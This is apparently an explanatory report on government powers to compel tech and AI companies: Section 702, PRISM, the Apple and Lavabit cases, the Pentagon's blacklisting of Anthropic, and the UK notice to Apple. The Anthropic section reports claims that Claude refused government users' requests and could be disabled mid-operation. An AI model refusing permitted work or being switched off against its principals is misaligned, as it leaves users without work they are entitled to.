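A US agency can order an American company to hand over messages from its servers. The main power for targeting foreigners abroad is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. A court approves the programme once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets, and the company cannot tell them about the order. The statute lapsed in June 2026, although collection continues under orders that run to March 2027. Section 702 very probably covers companies that host chatbots, though no court has publicly ruled that it does.

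Police can also obtain a search warrant for a suspect's account, and the FBI can demand basic subscriber records without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. Both apply to Americans as well as foreigners.

### How Section 702 works

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence may jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*. They must be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign policy. The target need not be a suspected spy or criminal, so an engineer in Berlin whose firm supplies a foreign army could qualify.

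The U.S. Code forbids the agencies to target an American anywhere, or anyone they know to be in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner abroad as a way of reaching a particular person in the United States. Within these limits, collection takes four steps:

1. The two officials send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges mostly sit in secret. It describes the kinds of intelligence they want and includes rules for choosing targets, searching the data and handling Americans' messages. The court usually has 30 days to review it, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American statutes.
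2. The officials send a company a directive, a binding instruction to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. The government pays the company for its help, and the law protects it from lawsuits over that help.
3. An NSA analyst chooses a target and a selector, which is an identifier the target uses, such as an email address or phone number. A person's name or a keyword does not count as a selector.
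4. The government sends the selector to the company, which hands over the communications to and from that account. It continues to do so until the NSA withdraws the selector.

One directive can cover many selectors, so the company does not receive a new court order for each person. The company also has little chance to judge whether a target is reasonable, because it does not see the analyst's reasons.

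The company must keep the collection secret when it carries out a directive. It may publish the number of national security demands it receives, but only in broad ranges. If it uses one of the more detailed permitted formats, it must also leave out the first order for a new product for about 18 months. A new AI service could therefore be under surveillance for some time before the published figures reflected it.

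A company may ask the court to change or cancel a directive. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it. Companies that do not comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to an NPR report on WBAA, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 89,138 targets in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024. A target can be a group as well as a person, and the NSA also receives the messages that other people send to a target. The programme is much larger than wiretaps on known terrorists, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the foreigners who use American internet services.

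### Yahoo's challenge

Yahoo tried to refuse directives it received in 2007 under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It argued that surveillance without warrants violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

The surveillance court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. The government threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data in May while it appealed. In August the appeals court ruled against Yahoo. The judges held that the government did not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and that the government's safeguards made the searches reasonable.

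The court published a censored version of its opinion in January 2009, without Yahoo's name. The public didn't learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013, after the first Snowden reports, and the government began releasing most of the court papers in September 2014. These papers are better evidence than a leaked budget request because they contain both sides' arguments and the judges' orders. The case shows that a large American company can fight a directive and lose without its customers finding out for years. Later companies might raise objections that Yahoo did not, but the ruling gives them little reason to expect success.

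### What PRISM gave the NSA

PRISM is the NSA's internal name for its collection of data from internet companies. The Guardian and the Washington Post revealed it on 6 June 2013, using slides from the Snowden files. The slides named nine services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. According to the slides, Microsoft was the first to join, in September 2007, and Apple the last, in October 2012.

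One slide described "collection directly from the servers" of these companies. Many readers took this to mean that NSA analysts could search the servers whenever they liked. Apple said that it had never heard of PRISM and that it gave no government agency direct access to its servers. Google and Facebook also denied giving such access.

The companies' denials were compatible with handing over data. They had no reason to know the NSA's internal name for the programme, and they could send the agency the contents of chosen accounts without giving it unrestricted access to their servers. The Washington Post later reported that another classified document described NSA staff sending instructions to equipment installed at "company-controlled locations", which is different from logging in to the companies' own servers.

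The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body with access to classified material, reported in July 2014 that the government sends selectors to the companies, which must then hand over the matching communications. The NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, had told the board that March that the companies had full knowledge of the collection.

The board's account is the best public evidence against the idea that PRISM let the NSA search everyone's data on the companies' servers. It does not describe each company's technical arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delivery is automatic or how closely employees check it. The distinction matters little to a person whose account the NSA has selected, because the agency receives the contents either way.

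### Collection from internet backbones

The NSA also uses Section 702 to collect traffic from internet backbones, the high-capacity cables and switches that connect large networks. It calls this upstream collection, and the directives for it go to telecommunications carriers. Equipment on the network is designed to filter out purely domestic traffic, and it scans the rest for selectors.

In a 2011 opinion, the surveillance court put collection under Section 702 at more than 250 million internet communications a year. About 91% came directly from internet companies, and the rest came from upstream collection. Upstream collection used to include messages that merely mentioned a target's selector, but the NSA stopped collecting these in 2017, and the law now forbids it.

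Encryption affects the two programmes differently. When someone uses a website protected by TLS, a carrier sees mostly unreadable data, and the NSA would need a weakness such as Dual EC to read it. The company that runs the website has to decrypt the data to provide its service, so a directive to that company yields readable data.

### The wider definition of 2024

The government can send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered telephone carriers, email and messaging services, companies that store or process data for the public, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, whose name remains secret, did not meet this definition, and the appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

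Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the law to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it excluded businesses that mainly serve as lodging, homes, community facilities or food outlets. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but the statute does not contain that limit. Senator Wyden warned that the wording could force many ordinary businesses to help with surveillance.

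### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, then passed short extensions while members argued about privacy. The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until April 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

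In early June, President Trump lost the support of Democrats who usually favour the law by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. The Senate voted by 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking up the House's bill. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it. The law lapsed at midnight the next day.

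Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved the programme for another year in March. The court's orders remain in force until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

Politicians disagreed about whether companies still had to obey. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that nobody had tested the question in court. The committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, feared that companies had lost their protection from lawsuits. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants tighter limits on the programme, told NPR that the law clearly requires companies to keep complying. She also expected the surveillance court to resolve any challenge quickly, because it has 30 days to do so.

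Later testimony fits Goitein's reading. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Users should therefore not assume that the lapse protects them, at least before March.

Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew the law before January, when the new Congress meets and Democrats take control of both chambers. Himes expects the new Congress to pass a "very different" version. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds suggested adding the renewal to the annual defence bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, 27 groups objected, and Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) said that adding the renewal to the bill would prevent privacy reforms.

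On 2 December, lawmakers were discussing whether to include the defence bill in a temporary funding package, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. No new vote on Section 702 had been reported by 3 December. If Congress waits until early 2027, it may have to act close to the March deadline. Goitein argues that this is less risky than supporters claim, because an application for new certifications would extend the old ones until the court ruled.

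### Could a directive reach a chatbot?

The wording of the law suggests that a company hosting a public chatbot is an electronic communication service provider. That term includes a "remote computing service", which federal law defines as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system (CaseMine's copy of the statute). A chatbot company processes its customers' prompts on its own computers and usually stores their conversations. If a court disagreed, the 2024 wording would probably still cover the company or the data centre it uses.

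The case is even stronger for Google and Microsoft, which were named on the PRISM slides and now run chatbots. The government would only have to establish that it can compel them to hand over chatbot data.

Suppose the NSA wanted to see what the engineer in Berlin had asked an American chatbot. It could send the company the email address he used to open his account. The company might then have to hand over his prompts, the model's answers, the files he uploaded, and logs showing when and from where he connected. The company might also have to deliver new conversations as they took place. His conversations might reveal more than his emails, since people give chatbots unfinished designs, code and questions they would not ask a colleague.

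Americans could be affected too. The agencies could not target an American user, but the engineer might paste in a message from an American customer or upload a contract with her name on it.

The company might object that a prompt is not a communication between two people, but the objection would probably fail because the statute allows the government to acquire foreign intelligence information, which can be in a stored file as well as in a message. No public ruling deals with this point.

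A company that deletes prompts immediately would have no old conversations to hand over, though it would still handle new ones. It is less clear whether the government could make the company start keeping them. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The order shows that a court may override a deletion policy, but it came in an ordinary civil case, so it does not show what a directive can require. An order to redesign the service would be compelled alteration, which raises further legal questions.

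No Section 702 directive for chatbot data is publicly known, but a company that received one would have to keep it secret. American authorities can already obtain chatbot records with ordinary warrants. Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal investigators had obtained one for a ChatGPT user's data in a child abuse case.

### Models on the user's own machine

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't receive prompts from people who run the model on their own computers, so a directive could not make the developer hand those prompts over. This is true of both OpenAI's and Alibaba's open-weight models.

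The protection depends on where the data goes. If the engineer rents an American cloud server to run the model, the cloud company could receive a directive, even if the model is Chinese. If he lets the model search the web or read his email, the companies that run those services will also hold some of his data. If he keeps everything on his own machine, the NSA could still try to break into it, but without a provider's help.

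## Can the United States compel a company to change its product?

No American statute clearly lets the government order an AI company or a phone maker to weaken its product. Congress has required only telephone carriers and some similar companies to build in access for the police. Officials have therefore tried to get help from other companies under broader laws, including one from 1789. Most of these attempts ended in secret or before an appeals court could rule on the main question. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force the AI company Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, but blacklisted it instead.

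### What telephone carriers must build

In the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital telephone networks would make wiretapping impossible. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the law behind the wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon later compromised. When the police have a court order or other legal authority, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications so that the police can intercept them as they happen;
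- provide data such as the numbers the customer calls;
- deliver all of this to a place outside the carrier's premises;
- keep the customer from noticing, and protect other people's communications.

CALEA also limits what officials can demand. They cannot require "any specific design" or stop a carrier from introducing a new service. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Carriers can therefore sell encryption that only the customer has the key to.

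In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. But the law exempts "information services", such as email and websites, which it defines as services that let people generate, store, process or retrieve information over a network. That definition describes a chatbot well, so a chatbot company probably has no duty under CALEA to make its service easy to tap.

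The Clinton administration had tried another approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. Companies did not have to use the chip. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could block the government's access and still keep the encryption. Few people bought devices with the chip, and the government had abandoned it by 1996. Buyers had little reason to choose a product that the government openly said it could unlock, which helps to explain why an agency might prefer a hidden backdoor.

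### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" for using powers they already have. The Act does not itself authorise searches, but if a judge has approved a search that the police cannot carry out alone, prosecutors can ask for a further order requiring a company to help.

The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1977. The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court's permission to record the numbers that suspects dialled. The telephone company refused to lease the lines that agents needed to attach their recording device secretly. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the company had to help. Judges have since applied three factors from the decision:

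1. The company must not be too far removed from the case. The suspects were using this company's lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
2. The order must not impose an unreasonable burden. The company already used such devices in its own business, and the FBI was going to pay it.
3. The company's help must be necessary. The FBI had found no other way to install the device without alerting the suspects.

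The company only had to provide facilities it already had, so the justices did not have to decide whether a court could make a company create something new.

### The iPhone cases of 2016

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search his work iPhone, which belonged to the county, but did not have the passcode. The phone made users wait after repeated wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply software that would remove the delays, disable the erase function and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes.

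The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone loads system software only if it carries Apple's signature. The order in effect required Apple to vouch, with its signature, for a program that defeated the iPhone's security. The order limited the program to this one phone and let Apple keep the program on its own premises.

Pym had issued the order before hearing from Apple, which asked her to cancel it. The two sides disagreed on every factor, and on what Congress had meant by staying silent:

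| Issue | The government's argument | Apple's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the case | Apple wrote the phone's software and controlled which programs it would run | Apple had only made and sold the phone |
| Burden | A large software company could easily write a little code for one phone | The work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and prosecutors would then demand it for many other phones |
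| Necessity | Only Apple could sign the software | The FBI had not shown that it had asked other agencies for help |
| Other laws | No statute forbade the order, so the court could fill the gap | Congress had limited such duties in CALEA and had chosen not to extend them |

Apple also argued that code is speech and that the order would therefore force it to express something it did not believe. Prosecutors answered that a program running on a single phone would convey no message to anyone. In a footnote, they added that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which they had not requested because they thought Apple would find that "less palatable". The key would have been far more powerful than the program, since its holder could make iPhones accept other software as Apple's.

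The day before the hearing in March, the government told Pym that an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said the method had worked and dropped the case. The method's success weakened the government's claim that only Apple could help. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI's technicians had not consulted all the bureau's own specialists before prosecutors went to court.

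Meanwhile, on 29 February, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help unlock a phone in a drug case. The phone ran an older system, so Apple could extract its data without writing new software, as Apple had done for the police many times before. Orenstein thought the government was asking the court for a power that Congress had considered and not granted, and that the three factors also favoured Apple. Prosecutors asked a more senior judge to overrule him, but withdrew the request in April after somebody gave them the passcode.

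Neither case therefore reached an appeals court, and neither magistrate's decision binds other judges. Apple's argument about burden might be weaker for a company that hosts an AI model, because it could change how its own servers treat one suspect without writing a new operating system. But the government could still use the All Writs Act only to support an existing warrant or similar court order.

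### Lavabit's encryption keys

The prosecutors' footnote cited the case of Lavabit, a small American email service. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record information about one customer's messages, such as the addresses of the people he wrote to. Court papers later revealed that the customer was Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted its connections with TLS, so the FBI could not read the information without the company's private keys. The same keys protected all of its roughly 400,000 users.

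Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to write code that would collect only the target's data, for $2,000 or somewhat more. Prosecutors declined. When the court ordered him to hand over the keys, he supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did after two days. He then closed the service.

The government said it would filter out everyone else's data, but users would have had to trust it to do so. The order compelled access without requiring Lavabit to change its software. For users, the effect could still have been much like that of a backdoor, since the service would have appeared secure while the FBI could decrypt the traffic. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty because Lavabit had not raised its main arguments in the lower court. The court did not decide whether the government can demand such keys.

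### Yahoo's email scanner and the meaning of "assistance"

The closest known American case to a secret order to alter a consumer service involves Yahoo. Citing former employees and another person familiar with the matter, Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had built a program in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information that intelligence officials had specified. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security, Alex Stamos, then left the company. He reportedly told his staff that a flaw in the program could have let hackers read stored emails.

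Yahoo's executives had reportedly complied in part because they expected to lose in court, as the company had in 2008. The next day, the New York Times gave a narrower account, in which Yahoo, under an order from the surveillance court, had adapted its filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital "signature" used by a terrorist organisation. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". That statement was in the present tense, so it did not deny that a scanner had existed in 2015.

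Neither the order nor the program is public, so the details are unconfirmed. If either newspaper account is right, the scanner was a backdoor, because Yahoo secretly changed its product for the American government.

The legal dispute is over what "assistance" means. A Section 702 directive can require a company's "assistance", and ordinary wiretap orders can require "technical assistance". The government can argue that these terms don't exclude writing software, and that a company usually has to do some technical work to deliver messages. A company can argue that assistance means help with a service as it already exists. When Congress wanted carriers to redesign their networks, it passed CALEA, which lists the carriers' duties and the limits on those duties. The surveillance statutes also require that the help cause "a minimum of interference" with the service.

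A federal appeals court relied on similar words in 2003, when the FBI wanted to listen to people in a car through its built-in emergency telephone system. The judges accepted that the company could be required to help with a wiretap, but they ruled against the FBI because the system could not handle emergencies while agents were listening. In 2018 prosecutors reportedly tried to make Facebook wiretap voice calls on Messenger. Facebook argued that it could comply only by rewriting code that all its users relied on or by hacking the suspect. Reuters reported that the judge sided with Facebook, but the ruling is sealed.

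In 2017 intelligence officials told Senator Wyden that the government had not asked the surveillance court to order a provider under Section 702 to change its encryption. Their answer did not cover companies that had made changes without resisting.

For an AI company, the purpose of the change would probably matter a great deal. An order to record one foreign target's conversations in full would resemble Yahoo's scanner, because both are meant to collect communications. It would be much harder to justify ordering the company to make its chatbot give that person insecure code, since Section 702 covers only the assistance needed to acquire intelligence.

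### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

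On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

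The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Officials often use it to give government orders priority over other orders. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate their goods and services on conditions he considers necessary. Courts have hardly tested these wider powers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the strength of the government's case depended on what it asked for.

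The Pentagon could have demanded the existing model without the contract terms that limited its use, arguing that this was the same product on new conditions, which the act allows the president to set. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of its service, so an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not sell. The act's regulations normally let a company reject orders for things it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought both arguments were reasonable, but that the breadth of the act somewhat favoured the government.

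The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly allow the president to demand one. Courts are also reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes the "development" of a "critical technology item", which could describe retraining. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this. But he thought the government would have a firmer basis than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel companies, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps.

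That reply would not answer the constitutional objection. If a company's choices in training a model are expression, an order to remove the model's restrictions would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A court would have to decide whether training Claude is more like editing a newspaper or setting the controls of a machine.

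The Pentagon wanted the unrestricted model for its own use and made the demand openly, so even forced retraining would not have been a backdoor. The government would have had to order a secret change to the version of Claude that other customers use, and nobody has reported such a demand. Congress last extended the Defense Production Act until September 2026, so any order under it after that depends on a renewal.

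### Two rulings on the blacklisting

Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act. They knew of only one earlier public use of the supply chain risk laws, against a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties.

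Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's justification in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the military would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden backdoors. American officials usually make this charge against Chinese companies. Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

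The designation relied on two statutes, which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. By then the Pentagon had backed away from the claim about backdoors. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Any change would require a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession does not mean that Claude or any other model is free of backdoors.

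The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She also found the government's behaviour inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

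The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, still objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's policies.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second statute by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic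 Ban* explains that a supplier's motive does not matter on this reading. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that it acted "with noble intentions".

Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. He also rejected the constitutional claims, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to respond afterwards.

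Lin had read similar evidence differently. In a 2025 case she described, Claude refused some prompts from a public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. One Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation abroad, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

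The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not enforce its contract terms through a model the Pentagon was already running. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both can be true, because a company that cannot change an installed model still decides how to train the next one.

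Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026)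 predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

The two cases were about whether the Pentagon could exclude a company that would not accept its terms. Neither court decided whether the government can order a company to retrain a model, because the Pentagon never issued such an order.

### Pressure without an order

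Federal law clearly requires telephone carriers to build in access for wiretaps. Courts can also make a company use facilities it already has, within the limits of *New York Telephone*. No public appellate ruling settles whether the government can make a company write new software to defeat its own security, surrender keys that protect all its users, or retrain a model. The Yahoo reports suggest that secret rulings may have gone further.

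The government may not need a clear answer, because a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the law behind it is doubtful. Rozenshtein reported that when Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed for classified work. They may have agreed more because they wanted the business than because they feared punishment. Any buyer can choose another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do so.

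The blacklisting went beyond an ordinary buyer's choice. Hegseth's first announcement barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

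Anthropic refused to give way, and its dispute became public. Another company might quietly accept a change to its product during contract talks. It would then never receive an order, so no court would review the change and no transparency report would count it.

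## What can Britain and Australia compel?

British and Australian ministers have less need for informal pressure because the law in each country lets them secretly order a company to build or keep a way of helping the police and intelligence agencies. A tribunal confirmed in November 2026 that Britain had given Apple such an order. Both laws probably cover companies that host AI models, although no court has publicly tested this.

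### The British notice

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. The notice is meant to ensure that the company can help when the authorities obtain a warrant for interception or hacking, or demand records such as who contacted whom. It does not itself entitle anyone to read a message. For example, a notice might require a storage company to keep the means to decrypt its customers' files, but the police would still need separate authorisation to see a particular customer's files.

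A notice can require a company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator", which includes encryption. This clearly covers a company that encrypts files and holds the keys. The government's power is less clear if only the customers hold the keys, because the company could then comply only by redesigning the product or dropping the feature.

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the act sets out the procedure:

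1. The home secretary consults the company and considers the likely benefits and cost, the number of users, and whether the company can technically comply.
2. The home secretary decides that the notice is necessary to secure the capability and proportionate to its purpose.
3. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews those two conclusions and approves or refuses the notice.
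4. The company must comply and may not reveal that the notice exists without permission. The notice expires after two years unless the home secretary renews it or adds to it.

The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, under which British judges usually ask whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably rather than making the decision themselves. The commissioner must also consider privacy carefully.

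A company that objects can refer the notice back to the home secretary. A technical board then examines the practical requirements and the cost, and a judicial commissioner examines whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company give evidence. The home secretary can confirm or change the notice only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, agrees. During the review, the company need not obey the disputed part, but it must not change its service in ways that would make it less able to help.

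Parliament added that freeze in 2024, when it also let the home secretary require a company to report certain planned changes before making them. This power applies only to companies that have already given help under the act, and no commissioner has to approve its use. It does not allow the home secretary to forbid a change. But if a company reported plans for stronger encryption, the home secretary could respond with a technical capability notice. If the company then asked for a review, the freeze could delay the launch. Apple warned in January 2024 that Britain could use the changes to "secretly veto" new protections for users everywhere.

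The home secretary can also give a notice to a foreign company and require it to act abroad. The government can go to court to enforce a notice against a company outside Britain if the notice concerns interception or communications records, but not if it concerns only hacking.

### Apple and the Home Office

By default, Apple holds the keys to most of the data that customers store on iCloud, so it can decrypt that data when it receives a warrant. If a customer turns on the optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP), only the customer holds the keys to most of that data. In January 2025 Britain's Home Office gave Apple a notice requiring it to provide access to ADP accounts as well, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

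The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to give it up. The company said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. The Record pointed out that if a notice was the reason for the withdrawal, Apple could not legally say so.

Apple challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, and the tribunal held its first hearing in private in March. In their ruling of 7 April, the two judges named the parties but did not say whether the press reports were accurate (Singh and Johnson, 2025). They said that holding a hearing without telling the public it was taking place would have been "a truly extraordinary step", as Silicon UK's *Court Rejects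 UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case* reported.

The American government objected too. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, warned that it could harm Americans' privacy. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later that month Computer Weekly reported that, according to a court filing, the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

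By early October the Home Office had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second one aimed only at British users, according to a Financial Times report cited in Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". A separate challenge by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued.

American pressure probably explains the narrower scope. If the reports are right, the first notice would have covered users outside Britain, including those in Germany and the United States, and the second does not. British users gained nothing from the change, and Apple still could not offer them ADP.

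The Home Office kept refusing to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld one such refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). That August, Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had filed a second complaint with the tribunal.

The tribunal published its judgment in *Apple Inc v Home Secretary and others* on 19 November, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal* listing. It held that the government had not shown that revealing the notice's existence would damage national security. The judgment confirmed that the Home Office "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or advisers had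 authorised briefings to newspapers about the order, according to extracts that Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple* (2026) took from another website.

The evidence that a notice exists is therefore as strong as any in this field, since it no longer depends on leaks. The notice's terms are still secret, and the tribunal issued other rulings that it will not publish. Accounts of what each notice covered still come from the press and the court filing.

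The tribunal has yet to decide whether the order is lawful, and TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* expects a final hearing in 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists five arguments from Apple:

- Britain cannot order the interception of communications outside the country.
- The act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers.
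- The Home Office did not consult Apple properly.
- The order interferes disproportionately with human rights.
- The government is treating Apple differently from other technology companies.

The second argument matters most for other products. If Apple wins on it, the government could still require a company to decrypt what it can, but could not stop the company from selling a product that only the customer can unlock. If Apple loses, the government's power will extend to a product's basic design.

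### Targeted access and everyone's security

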